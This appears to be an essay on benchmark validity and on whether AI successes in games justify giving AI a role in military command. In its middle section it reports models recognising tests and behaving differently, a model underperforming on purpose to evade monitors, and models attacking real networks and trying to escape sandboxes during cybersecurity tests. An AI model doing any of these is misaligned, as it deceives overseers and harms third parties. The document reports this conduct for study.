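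Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents could choose their own method, and their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. Because anyone could measure that improvement, difficulty of checking cannot fully explain poor results in research. These models may struggle to find promising ideas even when they can easily test them.

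The Remote Labor Index is strong evidence against a widening gap between performance on tasks a program can grade and tasks that take judgment to grade. No program can reliably grade its freelance projects, yet the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months. Meanwhile, scores on some verifiable benchmarks reached 98 percent or more, leaving almost no room to rise, so the gap in percentage points has been shrinking. However, a client's brief specifies what each project must deliver, so the index doesn't measure progress on deciding what work to do.

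In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers tested how well AI models design studies and choose research questions in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, even though this work has no answer key, but they mostly failed to choose better questions. This weakness may not last, since Hall and Myers also cite a broader analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. For now, a model's skill at designing studies is poor evidence that it can decide what to study.

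## When does a test score support a claim beyond the test?

A model's score for designing studies can be accurate and still mislead someone who reads it as a score for doing research. Psychologists have studied this problem in tests of people since at least the 1950s, and AI researchers now apply their work, called validity theory, to benchmarks.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability that people say it measures. A mathematics test in difficult English partly tests reading, so a pupil who is still learning English may fail it despite being good at mathematics. External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A pupil who does sums perfectly in a quiet classroom may get them wrong behind a busy shop counter.

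The hypothetical brigade agent won 95 of 100 simulated battles. The construct validity of that score depends on whether the agent won through tactical skill or by exploiting the simulator's artillery. Its external validity depends on whether the agent would keep winning when reports arrive late and the enemy fights differently.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, held that nobody can call a test valid without specifying what they want to conclude from its scores. A single score, such as the agent's 95 wins, can therefore be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Other theorists hold that a test is valid in itself if the ability causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views compatible, since one concerns what validity is and the other how to argue for it. They follow Kane and write the structure of such an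 argument as

M ∧ A → I

Drawing a broader inference from a measurement requires extra assumptions. One procedure is to state the inference precisely, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, this means narrowing a claim about models' error rates to a claim about how the models rank.

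Extending a score beyond the test assumes that the scoring rule reflects good performance, which is easy to overlook. In the ImageNet competition, a model named five possible labels for each picture and got full marks if the official label was among them. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct, while two other breeds of schnauzer and three more plausible labels would get no marks. The army's rule has a similar flaw, because an agent that takes the objective an hour after nightfall with few casualties loses the battle, while one that takes it in time with losses just under the limit wins.

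Low scores also need further assumptions to support a broader claim. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, using data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that to conclude from these scores that nobody can predict such outcomes, we must also assume, among other things, that the models were varied enough and that the survey had recorded the relevant facts. Similarly, an army whose agent lost 95 battles could not conclude from that alone that no AI system can plan an attack.

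### The state of language-model benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well benchmark designers support such assumptions. They began with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences up to 2024 and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers concluded.

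| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Designers defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Designers offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Designers compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Designers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Test consisted of complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the benchmarks' definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", were contested, so two benchmarks said to measure the same quality could measure different things. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of papers that they assessed twice. A benchmark may still be valid without evidence of its validity, but when a model is reported to be good at "reasoning", the benchmark's designers have often never tested whether the score measures reasoning.

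A test that reuses old material may cover less than it appears to. AIME is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a model's score on AIME questions would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

A common check on construct validity is to see whether scores on related tests rise and fall together, but passing this check is not enough. Reynolds describes an experiment by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47), as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. But for both sexism and racism, models that scored higher on the questionnaires tended to show less bias in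 matching practical tasks.

### A score needs a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state what they think being capable at a task consists in, because every reading of a score already assumes some answer. The usual answer is that capability is a model's true average performance, and that its observed score is this average plus random error. This treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, which designers of school tests often use, takes difficulty into account. In a simple version, an agent of ability θ wins a battle of difficulty b with probability

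P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If the brigade agent wins 95 percent of battles of difficulty 0, its ability is about 2.94. The formula then predicts that it will win 72 percent of battles of difficulty 2, which the average alone could not predict. But this prediction assumes that one number can describe an agent's ability in every battle, and the results of KataGo, a Go program, did not fit on a single scale.

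Other theories break capability down into skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a right answer is evidence of both. For other questions, any one of several skills is enough. If winning a simulated battle requires both anticipating the enemy's reserves and using artillery well, 95 wins are evidence that the agent can do both. If either skill is enough, the agent may have only one. The number of wins does not show which of these two theories of the battle is right.

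Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available language models on eight tasks and analysed the same answers under four theories. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but got a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. When they added general knowledge to the assumed skills, the models' estimated social reasoning rose, because lack of knowledge could now explain some of the models' mistakes. They don't say which theory is correct, but they ask evaluators to report what a higher score is supposed to mean and whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories.

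Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes a stricter requirement, under which a benchmark fails if a system that lacks the ability could still pass it. The army's test fails by this standard if long bombardments are enough to win. One objection is that users need a score to predict results, which it can do even if nobody knows what ability produces it. This objection is a good one for a company that can compare scores with results every week. The army has no results from real attacks, so it has to rely much more on understanding why its agent wins.

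### Two sound steps can make an unsound chain

An argument from a test to a decision usually has several steps, and different people often supply the evidence for each. Reynolds argues that every step can be sound while the whole argument is not:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference from the start of C₁ to the end of C₂. The struck-out arrow means "does not imply".

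High scores on separate parts of a legal research process do not show that the final memos are reliable. Suppose that a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and that lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in the memos it helps produce. If the research program overlooks a decisive case in 20 percent of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are still wrong. In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two of them, each produced false or unsupported statements on more than 17 percent of queries.

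As a remedy, Reynolds proposes an audit that compares the end of each step with the start of the next on five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The table applies these fields to the brigade agent.

| Field | Simulated battles | Plans revised by a staff | Attacks in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The agent, giving orders throughout | The agent's written plan, after officers revise it | A brigade carrying out the revised plan |
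| Population | Battles the simulator generates | Planning tasks set in exercises | Attacks the army orders |
| Conditions | Reports as the simulator delivers them | Reports and deadlines of the exercise | Late or false reports, fear, exhaustion |
| Outcome | Objective held by nightfall within a loss limit | Serious faults left in the plan | Benefit to the war effort |
| Period | The version tested | The version used in the exercise | Later versions, against an enemy that has adapted |

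**From wins to tactical skill.** Tactical skill has no column because it is an interpretation of the wins rather than a set of cases to sample. To use it to link the wins to the next column, the army has to replace it with a claim it can test, such as that agents with more simulated wins write plans with fewer serious faults. Testing this takes several agents, because one agent has only one win rate. Checking 200 of that agent's plans would show how good they are, but not whether simulated wins predict good plans.

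In the simulator, the agent gives orders throughout the battle and can correct a poor plan within minutes. A staff revising the agent's plan receives only the plan, which has to work without those corrections. An agent could therefore win 95 battles through quick reactions and still write bad plans.

Suppose the army tests several agents and finds that officers catch 90 percent of faulty plans. Even when all five fields match, this figure can mislead. Let B be an agent's record in the simulator, D whether its draft plan is faulty, and Z whether a serious fault remains after revision. Then

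P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the two possibilities for the draft, faulty and sound. The army needs to know how often officers miss the faults of agents with this particular record, but it has measured only an average over all the agents. Perhaps four fifths of the faulty plans contain obvious mistakes, such as sending tanks across a river without a bridge, and officers catch all of these. The rest have subtle faults, such as relying on artillery to destroy trenches, and officers catch half. That gives the average of 90 percent. If the best agent makes only subtle mistakes, officers catch just half of its faulty plans. With faults in 10 percent of its drafts, 5 percent of the revised plans would still be faulty, whereas the average predicts 1 percent.

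The same error can also affect both steps. If the officers check their revised plans in the same simulator, a plan that works only because the simulator makes artillery too powerful will pass both tests, so the second pass adds little evidence.

**From revised plans to results in war.** The army has no observations of results in war, and every field changes. A change in period alone can matter a great deal. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer in which a single factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models on four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent once newer reasoning models arrived. The relation between simulated wins and good plans could weaken in the same way when the army updates its agents.

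The army could skip the early steps of the inference by giving the same planning tasks to staffs with and without the agent and comparing their final plans. Reynolds calls this replacement because the study makes the simulated wins unnecessary as evidence, rather than confirming what people inferred from them. The study would be better evidence for using the agent in exercises, but the army would still have to infer from exercises how the agent would perform in war.

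Reynolds concedes that Kane's theory can already accommodate all these assumptions, so the audit contributes a way of finding them. No one yet knows whether evaluators who use the audit catch more failures, and Reynolds calls for studies to test this.

### Systems that recognise a test

A driver who keeps to the speed limit during a driving test may not do so the next day. An AI model can likewise behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most in tests of whether a model will behave safely, since the model may be capable of harm and avoid it only during the test.

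Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Longterm Wiki puts the rate at 58 percent, compared with 22 percent for the earlier Opus 4.1. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not properly assess the later Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was so aware of being tested.

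Counting a model's remarks about being tested is an unreliable way to measure whether it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more such remarks than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributed mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) also covers unspoken awareness and attempts to suppress its internal signs. In one such experiment, described by Longterm Wiki, spoken awareness fell from about 80 percent to between 0 and 40 percent, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 percent. The perfect score in the ordinary test therefore probably overstated how well the model behaves, although interfering with a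 model's internal activity may also change its behaviour in other ways.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem called oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Ability scores can also mislead, since Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

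If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running ten thousand recognisable tests would estimate its behaviour in those tests very precisely but would not show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

### A real network mistaken for a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic found that four Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

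Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents the company found as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly described their targets as part of the exercise, and Anthropic assumed they believed this. In September, Anthropic revised this account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its own statements.

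The company had meanwhile rerun the models from points in the original records, changing the evidence they were given. Stronger evidence that the network was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It acted against that company in about 69 percent of unaltered reruns and in 67 percent when researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. The rate fell to 23 percent with a notice that access was forbidden, and to zero with an explicit instruction from the operator. Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended on whether it had permission rather than on whether the target was real. An army could investigate its agent's 95 wins in the same way, by changing one feature of the battles at a time.

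Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the incidents. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated. The company then built such a test and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rates don't show how often the newer models would do harm on a real network, because in every harmful run the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

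The ranking of models also didn't carry over from one test to another, although it had with ImageNet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm in 27 percent of runs of the first test, far less often than Mythos 5. In another test, Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out of a restricted environment in 70 percent of runs, and Mythos 5 in 59 percent. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty from recent incidents.

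Anthropic suspects that training contributed to the mistake. Many of its training tasks are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one when they are unsure. An army that trained a language model mostly on simulated battles could give it the same bias. Exercises might never expose the problem, because the model would be correct to conclude that it was in a simulation.

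## How have game successes been used to argue for AI in command?

Military writers have cited AI's victories at Go, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2 to support very different conclusions. Some conclude that armed forces should fund research into AI for command, others that AI should advise commanders, and a few that it should make some of their decisions. Even if a victory justifies funding research, it may be far too little evidence for letting a program order an attack.

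### Research worth paying for

Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, describe a US Army Research Laboratory project on AI for command and control. They expected that a human staff would be unable to handle future battles fought at once on land, in the air, in space and in computer networks. Reinforcement learning systems had beaten leading players of Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which they called "complex, relatively unstructured, partial-information, strategic games". Command in battle has some similarities with these games, so they thought the same methods might help there.

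They wrote only that the victories suggest a potential, and that many questions about the methods' limits remain open. But StarCraft II is more structured than "relatively unstructured" implies, because it has a fixed list of units, fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

The failures of older software gave Narayanan and colleagues another reason. Since the 1990s, the US military had funded software to plan air operations or anticipate an enemy's moves. It worked until someone had to add a new weapon or tactic, which required slow, expensive reprogramming by hand. A system that learned from experience might avoid this. But the game-playing systems had a similar problem. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, reports that whenever Dota 2's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on their network, because training a new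 one would have cost too much.

The case for funding the research holds despite this objection, because an army needs only a reasonable chance that the method will help, and the research can test the doubtful premises. One of the project's three research questions was how to make agents perform reasonably when someone adds details they have not encountered before.

A US Navy laboratory planned to move from games to command in small steps. Piedfort (2021), in *The ultimate game of chess*, quotes the laboratory's AI manager, Doug Lange, who called chess simple compared with warfare but said that with enough changes "it starts to look like a command and control problem". His team began with commercial science-fiction games, then used a British game about hunting submarines and an Australian one about surface warfare. Unlike war, all these games have rules that people wrote. Piedfort concedes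 that the allied games "only vaguely resemble" military decision-making.

Researchers also use games because they have little other data. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the US military doesn't have enough usable records of its officers' decisions to train AI that could support a staff, whereas commercial games can supply records of players' decisions in bulk. This shortage is a good reason to experiment with games, but it is not evidence that games resemble war.

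### Advice from an alien strategist

The Navy laboratory wanted AI to give advice. In its short film *Conflict 2037*, an AI agent named Kennedy recommends a course of action to an admiral, whose staff question Kennedy before agreeing.

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect AI to give advice that officers cannot easily question. Their evidence is AlphaZero's unorthodox play, AlphaStar's unusual strategies, and a move by AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that Go masters first took for a mistake. They infer that advanced AI will make exceptionally good strategic judgments, and that the best will be the hardest to understand. They conclude that AI should "shape command decisions" at the higher levels of war. Their historical model is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which General Grant abandoned his army's supply lines. His subordinate Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and Grant won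 the campaign.

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was strange and good, but a bad plan can be just as strange. If the brigade agent proposed bombarding some trenches for nine hours and then walking in, its officers would be baffled, but the agent might only be exploiting a flaw in how the simulator models artillery. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol under the same rules it had practised with, so what it had learned about good moves still applied. Sherman's trust in Grant also had a better basis than a game record, because he had served under Grant in real campaigns.

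As a safeguard, Hill and Blair propose that several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, with a plan reaching the commander only if they agree. If the systems disagreed, a human would get involved. Hill and Blair compare this to artillery, where crews calculate firing data independently and correct their aim after seeing where the first shells land.

This would catch errors peculiar to one system, but not errors that all the systems share. Separately trained Go programs, for example, shared KataGo's weakness to ring attacks. If every system had been trained in a simulator with overpowered artillery, their plans might all include the bombardment. The comparison with correcting aim fails for a related reason, because gunners compare their shots with the target, while the systems' plans would be compared only with each other.

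Game victories are a good reason to let AI suggest plans in exercises, where officers can examine the suggestions and a bad one does little harm, but not a good reason for a wartime commander to follow a plan that nobody can check.

### Decisions by machine

Scharre's article contains the clearest argument from games to command itself. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, human and AI players have the same information, resources and units.
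2. Any advantage must therefore come from processing information, making decisions and taking actions, which is command and control.
3. AI players have beaten the best humans.
4. So machines can greatly outperform people at command and control, which could be a major advantage in war.

Premise 1 is not quite right, because AlphaStar at first had the advantage of not needing to move a camera. The larger problem is that "command and control" changes meaning between steps 2 and 4. In the games, it means using units that obey instantly to pursue a goal set by the rules, whereas military command includes choosing the goal.

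Scharre concedes that the particular algorithms and tactics would not work in real combat, but he expects more general strengths to carry over, including speed, precision, coordination and calculated risk-taking. Speed is the most likely to transfer, since it comes from the computer. Coordination is less certain, because it depends on units doing exactly what the program orders. Calculated risk-taking requires a good estimate of the chances, which OpenAI's agents acquired by playing Dota 2 a vast number of times. Scharre also reports, against his own case, that when OpenAI let an audience choose a weak team of characters for its agents, the agents stuck to familiar tactics that no longer suited the team.

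He writes that militaries that trained algorithms for command might leave their rivals "demoralized and helpless", but he recommends spending more on prototypes, experiments and wargames (simulations of conflict in which players' decisions affect the outcome). His evidence supports the recommendation much better than the prediction.

The strategist Kenneth Payne used poker to link games and war. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne (2015) summarised part of a paper he had written with Kareem Ayoub. He noted that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had compared war to a game of cards, since both are full of uncertainty and chance, and that AI had recently "solved" poker. Payne expected AI to take over tactical decisions on the battlefield and to act too fast for senior officers to control. He thought the poker program, Cepheus, had won by recognising patterns in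 its opponents' behaviour, which would be useful in war. But Cepheus had solved only a two-player version with fixed bet sizes, and it had computed its strategy by playing against itself, so its success was not evidence that it could recognise patterns in an enemy's behaviour.

Payne also saw a problem that a better poker program would not solve. Commanders cannot give a machine all its goals in advance, because they often discover how hard they want to fight, and for what, only as events unfold. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Payne (2018) therefore gave AI a tactical role first. At the strategic level, it would serve as an "oracle" that tests accepted ideas and finds an enemy's weaknesses. He described the AI of the time as "rather narrow and brittle". According to *Warbots*, a War on the Rocks review of his later book, he wants rules even for tactical machines, including a rule that they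 kill only those he wants them to kill.

Game results support Payne's tactical role for AI better than they would support a strategic one, because a tactical task, such as shooting down an incoming missile, can have a clear goal and quick feedback, as a game does. AI would still need to be tested on each such task.

Other officers seem to have gone further. At a London arms fair in September 2019, Keith Dear, then a wing commander in the Royal Air Force, presented AI as about to revolutionise decision-making (Dear 2019, *The Science of Information Warfare*). His headings included "Out of the loop & off the team", which suggests he expected AI to make some decisions without people, and "Otherworldly moves", which recalls how Go players talked about AlphaGo. Hunter and Bowen, in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, cite his journal article of the same year among the work of "military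 AI optimists".

Within weeks of AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, a Chinese military journal published a summary of a workshop on the match and what it meant for command decisions. The Hoover Institution considers AlphaGo part of the reason the Chinese government decided to support AI so strongly.

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) studied what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) hoped to do with AI. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published the study, highlights the PLA's focus on AI-enabled command decisions. Some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people could no longer keep up with the fighting. According to an article in Lawfare, they concluded that keeping humans in the loop could then become a liability and AI might have to take a greater part in command. These were forecasts rather than plans. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化*, also from 2017, describes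 the PLA as still at an early stage of speculation and experiment, with PLA writers considering AI both for command and for supporting human decisions.

AlphaGo's victory was weak evidence for the forecast that war would become too fast for people. The match showed that a program could choose better moves than a champion, but the argument for removing people depends on speed, and a game between AlphaGo and Lee took hours.

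### From poker to Mindgame

One line of poker research led to a military contract and then to a tournament run by the US Marine Corps. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professional players at two-player poker without fixed bet sizes. In an interview published by Fortune (2017), project leader Tuomas Sandholm described some of Libratus's algorithms as "game-independent", meaning they were not specific to poker.

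Libratus used counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and keeps a running total, for each situation, of how much better each action would have done than what it did. It then chooses actions in proportion to these totals, ignoring any that are negative. Suppose that with a certain hand, betting would have won 30 chips more in total, calling 10 more, and folding 5 fewer. The program will then bet three quarters of the time, call one quarter of the time and never fold.

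Sandholm's description is fair, because nothing in this calculation is specific to cards. But the calculation requires the outcome of every action the program didn't take. The rules of poker determine those outcomes, whereas for a battle they have to come from a simulator, and the strategy will be no better than the simulator's predictions.

According to CNAS (2019), Sandholm founded the company Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt this technology for government uses such as wargames and planning simulations. In August it won a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, in support of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military* reports his claim that the approach could handle simulations with a physical space, for instance by deciding where to place military units.

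The next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at poker with more than two players. U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* presents this research as extremely relevant to military problems, noting that poker players bluff, "much like military strategy". Quartz reports a promise that nobody would apply the poker-specific code to defence. The promise did not cover the underlying method, which is the part that carries over from poker to war, so Strategy Robot could still sell military applications of the same research.

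In *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, Harper (2026) describes the Mindgame Tournament, which the Marine Corps announced on 14 October 2026. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors can play against Strategy Robot's AI from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. They play online in Command Professional Edition, a commercial military simulation, in scenarios that involve drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups. According to the announcement, the AI assesses the battle continuously and adapts to its opponent instead of following a script. After each game, players can discuss their decisions with a large language model that has access to the game's data.

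The program's stated job is to be "a highly trained adversary in digital wargames versus humans", which is much more modest than AI command. The Marine Corps calls the tournament a "pathway event towards integrating Super Intelligence into wargaming", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Marine Corps University, the organiser, already runs a wargaming club called Fight Club, where members practise tactical and operational decisions.

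The inference from games is sound for this purpose. The Marines want a strong opponent in a simulation, so a win in that simulation is direct evidence of the skill they need, whereas the army in the brigade example wanted to go from simulated battles to a real one. Flaws in the software still matter. If the AI wins by exploiting weapons that are too effective in the simulation, the players will learn to defend against attacks that no real enemy could make.

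A run of victories in Mindgame would also be better evidence of robustness than a short exhibition match, because many players will have four months to look for weaknesses and the chance to win prizes. It would still not show that the AI could command a real carrier group. Developers of another AI for Marine wargames reject that goal. NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023) reports that they removed shortcuts that game programs normally use but that would "never work in real warfare", and quotes one of them as saying, "We know we want humans giving commands."

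### Arguments that do not start from games

Many arguments for delegating decisions to AI would be just as strong if no program had ever won a game.

The most common argument is speed. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose. A person who takes a minute to approve each shot cannot stop missiles that arrive every ten seconds. But fast decisions help only if they are good enough, and Lacey relies on a forecast for that. He says his predictions require AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest.

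The volume of data is a better argument for AI that sorts and summarises than for AI that decides. Narayanan and colleagues describe commanders who already suffer from information overload. A program that picks out the twenty important reports from ten thousand would reduce that load, and an army could test it by checking which important reports it missed. The commander could still choose what to do.

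Fear of rivals appears in almost all these texts. Hill and Blair warn that commanders who reject AI's recommendations risk defeat by an enemy who accepts them, and Narayanan and colleagues cite Chinese work on AI for command as a reason to move quickly. Chinese writers had based their early thinking partly on close study of American projects, according to The Strategy Bridge. Each side can therefore treat the other's interest as evidence that the technology works, even if neither has good evidence of its own. A rival's adoption of AI is a reason to investigate it and prepare defences against it, but copying the rival makes sense only if the system improves decisions.

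The remaining argument is that AI would avoid some human errors. Payne points out that it would be free of groupthink, excessive optimism and the tendency to notice only evidence that confirms existing beliefs. People certainly make such mistakes in war. But AI makes errors of its own, as when Anthropic's models treated a real company's network as part of an exercise, so the two should be compared on their total errors.

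None of these arguments depends on games, but each needs evidence that the AI is competent at the task in question. Advocates can easily cite game victories instead, without anyone noticing that this evidence is missing. Results from the task itself, such as the number of targets a system identified correctly, would be better evidence.

### What armed forces delegate now

Armed forces already use AI widely in their headquarters, mostly for analysis and advice. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help staffs understand a battle and find targets. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO declared its version fully operational in August 2026, after exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in which about 550 people used it. The US Department of Defense lists command and control among its priorities for faster adoption of AI.

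General-purpose models are spreading too. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a push to use AI throughout the department, including a plan to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified networks. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the department's GenAI.mil service reached 1.5 million users in six months. That number doesn't measure how many decisions those users have handed over to AI. Harper and a colleague reported that the US Army's I Corps was also receiving parts of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new system for sharing data and directing forces, in October 2026. A headquarters can use such a system without letting software choose what its troops do.

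Nichols goes further and wants to treat AI agents as subordinates, with human commanders who give them missions and are responsible for all the risk. He would qualify agents task by task on real missions rather than rely on a general score. He notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. However, his own experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby project that uses dozens of them to search for cheap computer hardware. Inferring from this that agents can follow a commander's intent in war is another large generalization from a narrow success.

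AI advises when a person makes the choice and has enough time and information to reject its recommendation. If the person approves everything because there is no time to check, the AI in effect decides, even if the order is in the person's name.

Targeting shows how AI advice can turn into a decision. Lacey writes that Maven made targeting five times faster, that adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster, and that this allowed more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. That averages about one every four minutes, though officers may have spent longer on each strike, since many can work at once. Lacey also repeats a report about Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies people as targets. Early in the Gaza war, it reportedly produced targets so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each, which is hardly long enough to find a mistake in the evidence.

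## How does command differ from games, and do the differences rule AI out?

The case for letting AI command depends on how much war resembles a game. Most writers have argued about this in general terms, but the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, tried to measure it. The US Air Force's research laboratory had asked RAND where AI could help with command and control (C2). In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) scored ten games and ten C2 processes on the same ten characteristics.

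### Ten ways for a problem to be hard

The games ranged from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II and included two standard AI test problems, one of which was balancing a pole on a moving cart. The command and control (C2) processes ranged from planning the flight of a Tomahawk missile to choosing new targets during a nuclear war. Each characteristic makes a problem harder and is scored from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). The table gives average RAND scores, with StarCraft II, the most warlike game, shown separately.

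| What makes the problem hard | Ten games | StarCraft II | Ten C2 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data for training and testing | 0.2 | 0 | 2.9 |
| High stakes | 0.1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Changing conditions | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Noise and clutter | 0.1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Incomplete information | 0.9 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Hard to split into separate parts | 1.1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Unpredictable results of actions | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
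| Many possible situations and actions | 1.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Need for fast responses | 3.4 | 4 | 2.2 |

The median game had two or three of the ten characteristics, while the median C2 process had nine.

Command differs from games most in data and stakes. A game is a perfect simulator of itself, so a program can play it millions of times, but for finding missing aircrew there were only dozens of past cases and no simulator. Conditions also change much more in war than in a game like chess, where the rules stay the same. In the 1991 Gulf War, 20 to 40 percent of air missions changed between planning and execution.

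Complexity hardly differs at all. War contains far more detail than Go, but planners leave most of it out. Someone planning a Tomahawk's flight sets a series of points on its route and doesn't steer it between them. The scores therefore give no support to the common objection that war is simply too complex for a program that has mastered games. They also weaken the argument that command needs AI for its speed, since these staff processes mostly take hours or days. (RAND did not score the fastest military tasks, such as manoeuvring a fighter.)

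The C2 processes had fairly clear goals, and three of the ten scored 0 on the scale for unclear goals. This is partly because RAND chose tasks that a staff carries out once somebody has set the aim, and did not include decisions such as whether a hill is worth taking.

The scoring has weaknesses. Two researchers scored each game, and their scores never differed by more than a point. But only one serving or retired officer scored each C2 process, so Walsh and colleagues could not check whether another officer would have agreed. If officers tend to give higher scores than researchers, part of the gap between games and C2 processes comes from who did the scoring. Including tic-tac-toe and Tetris also made games look easier. StarCraft II, taken by itself, comes much closer to the C2 processes on incomplete information, but it still scores 0 for scarce data, changing conditions and stakes, so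 the largest differences remain.

### What command requires of an AI system

The RAND team also listed eight capabilities that an AI system might have. A system can be:

- computationally efficient, so that it copes with larger problems without needing far more time or memory;
- data-efficient, so that it needs few examples;
- sound, so that it gives only valid answers;
- optimal, so that it gives the best answers;
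- robust, so that it copes with the unexpected;
- able to learn;
- explainable, so that an expert can understand its answers;
- assured, so that an expert can establish that it works as intended.

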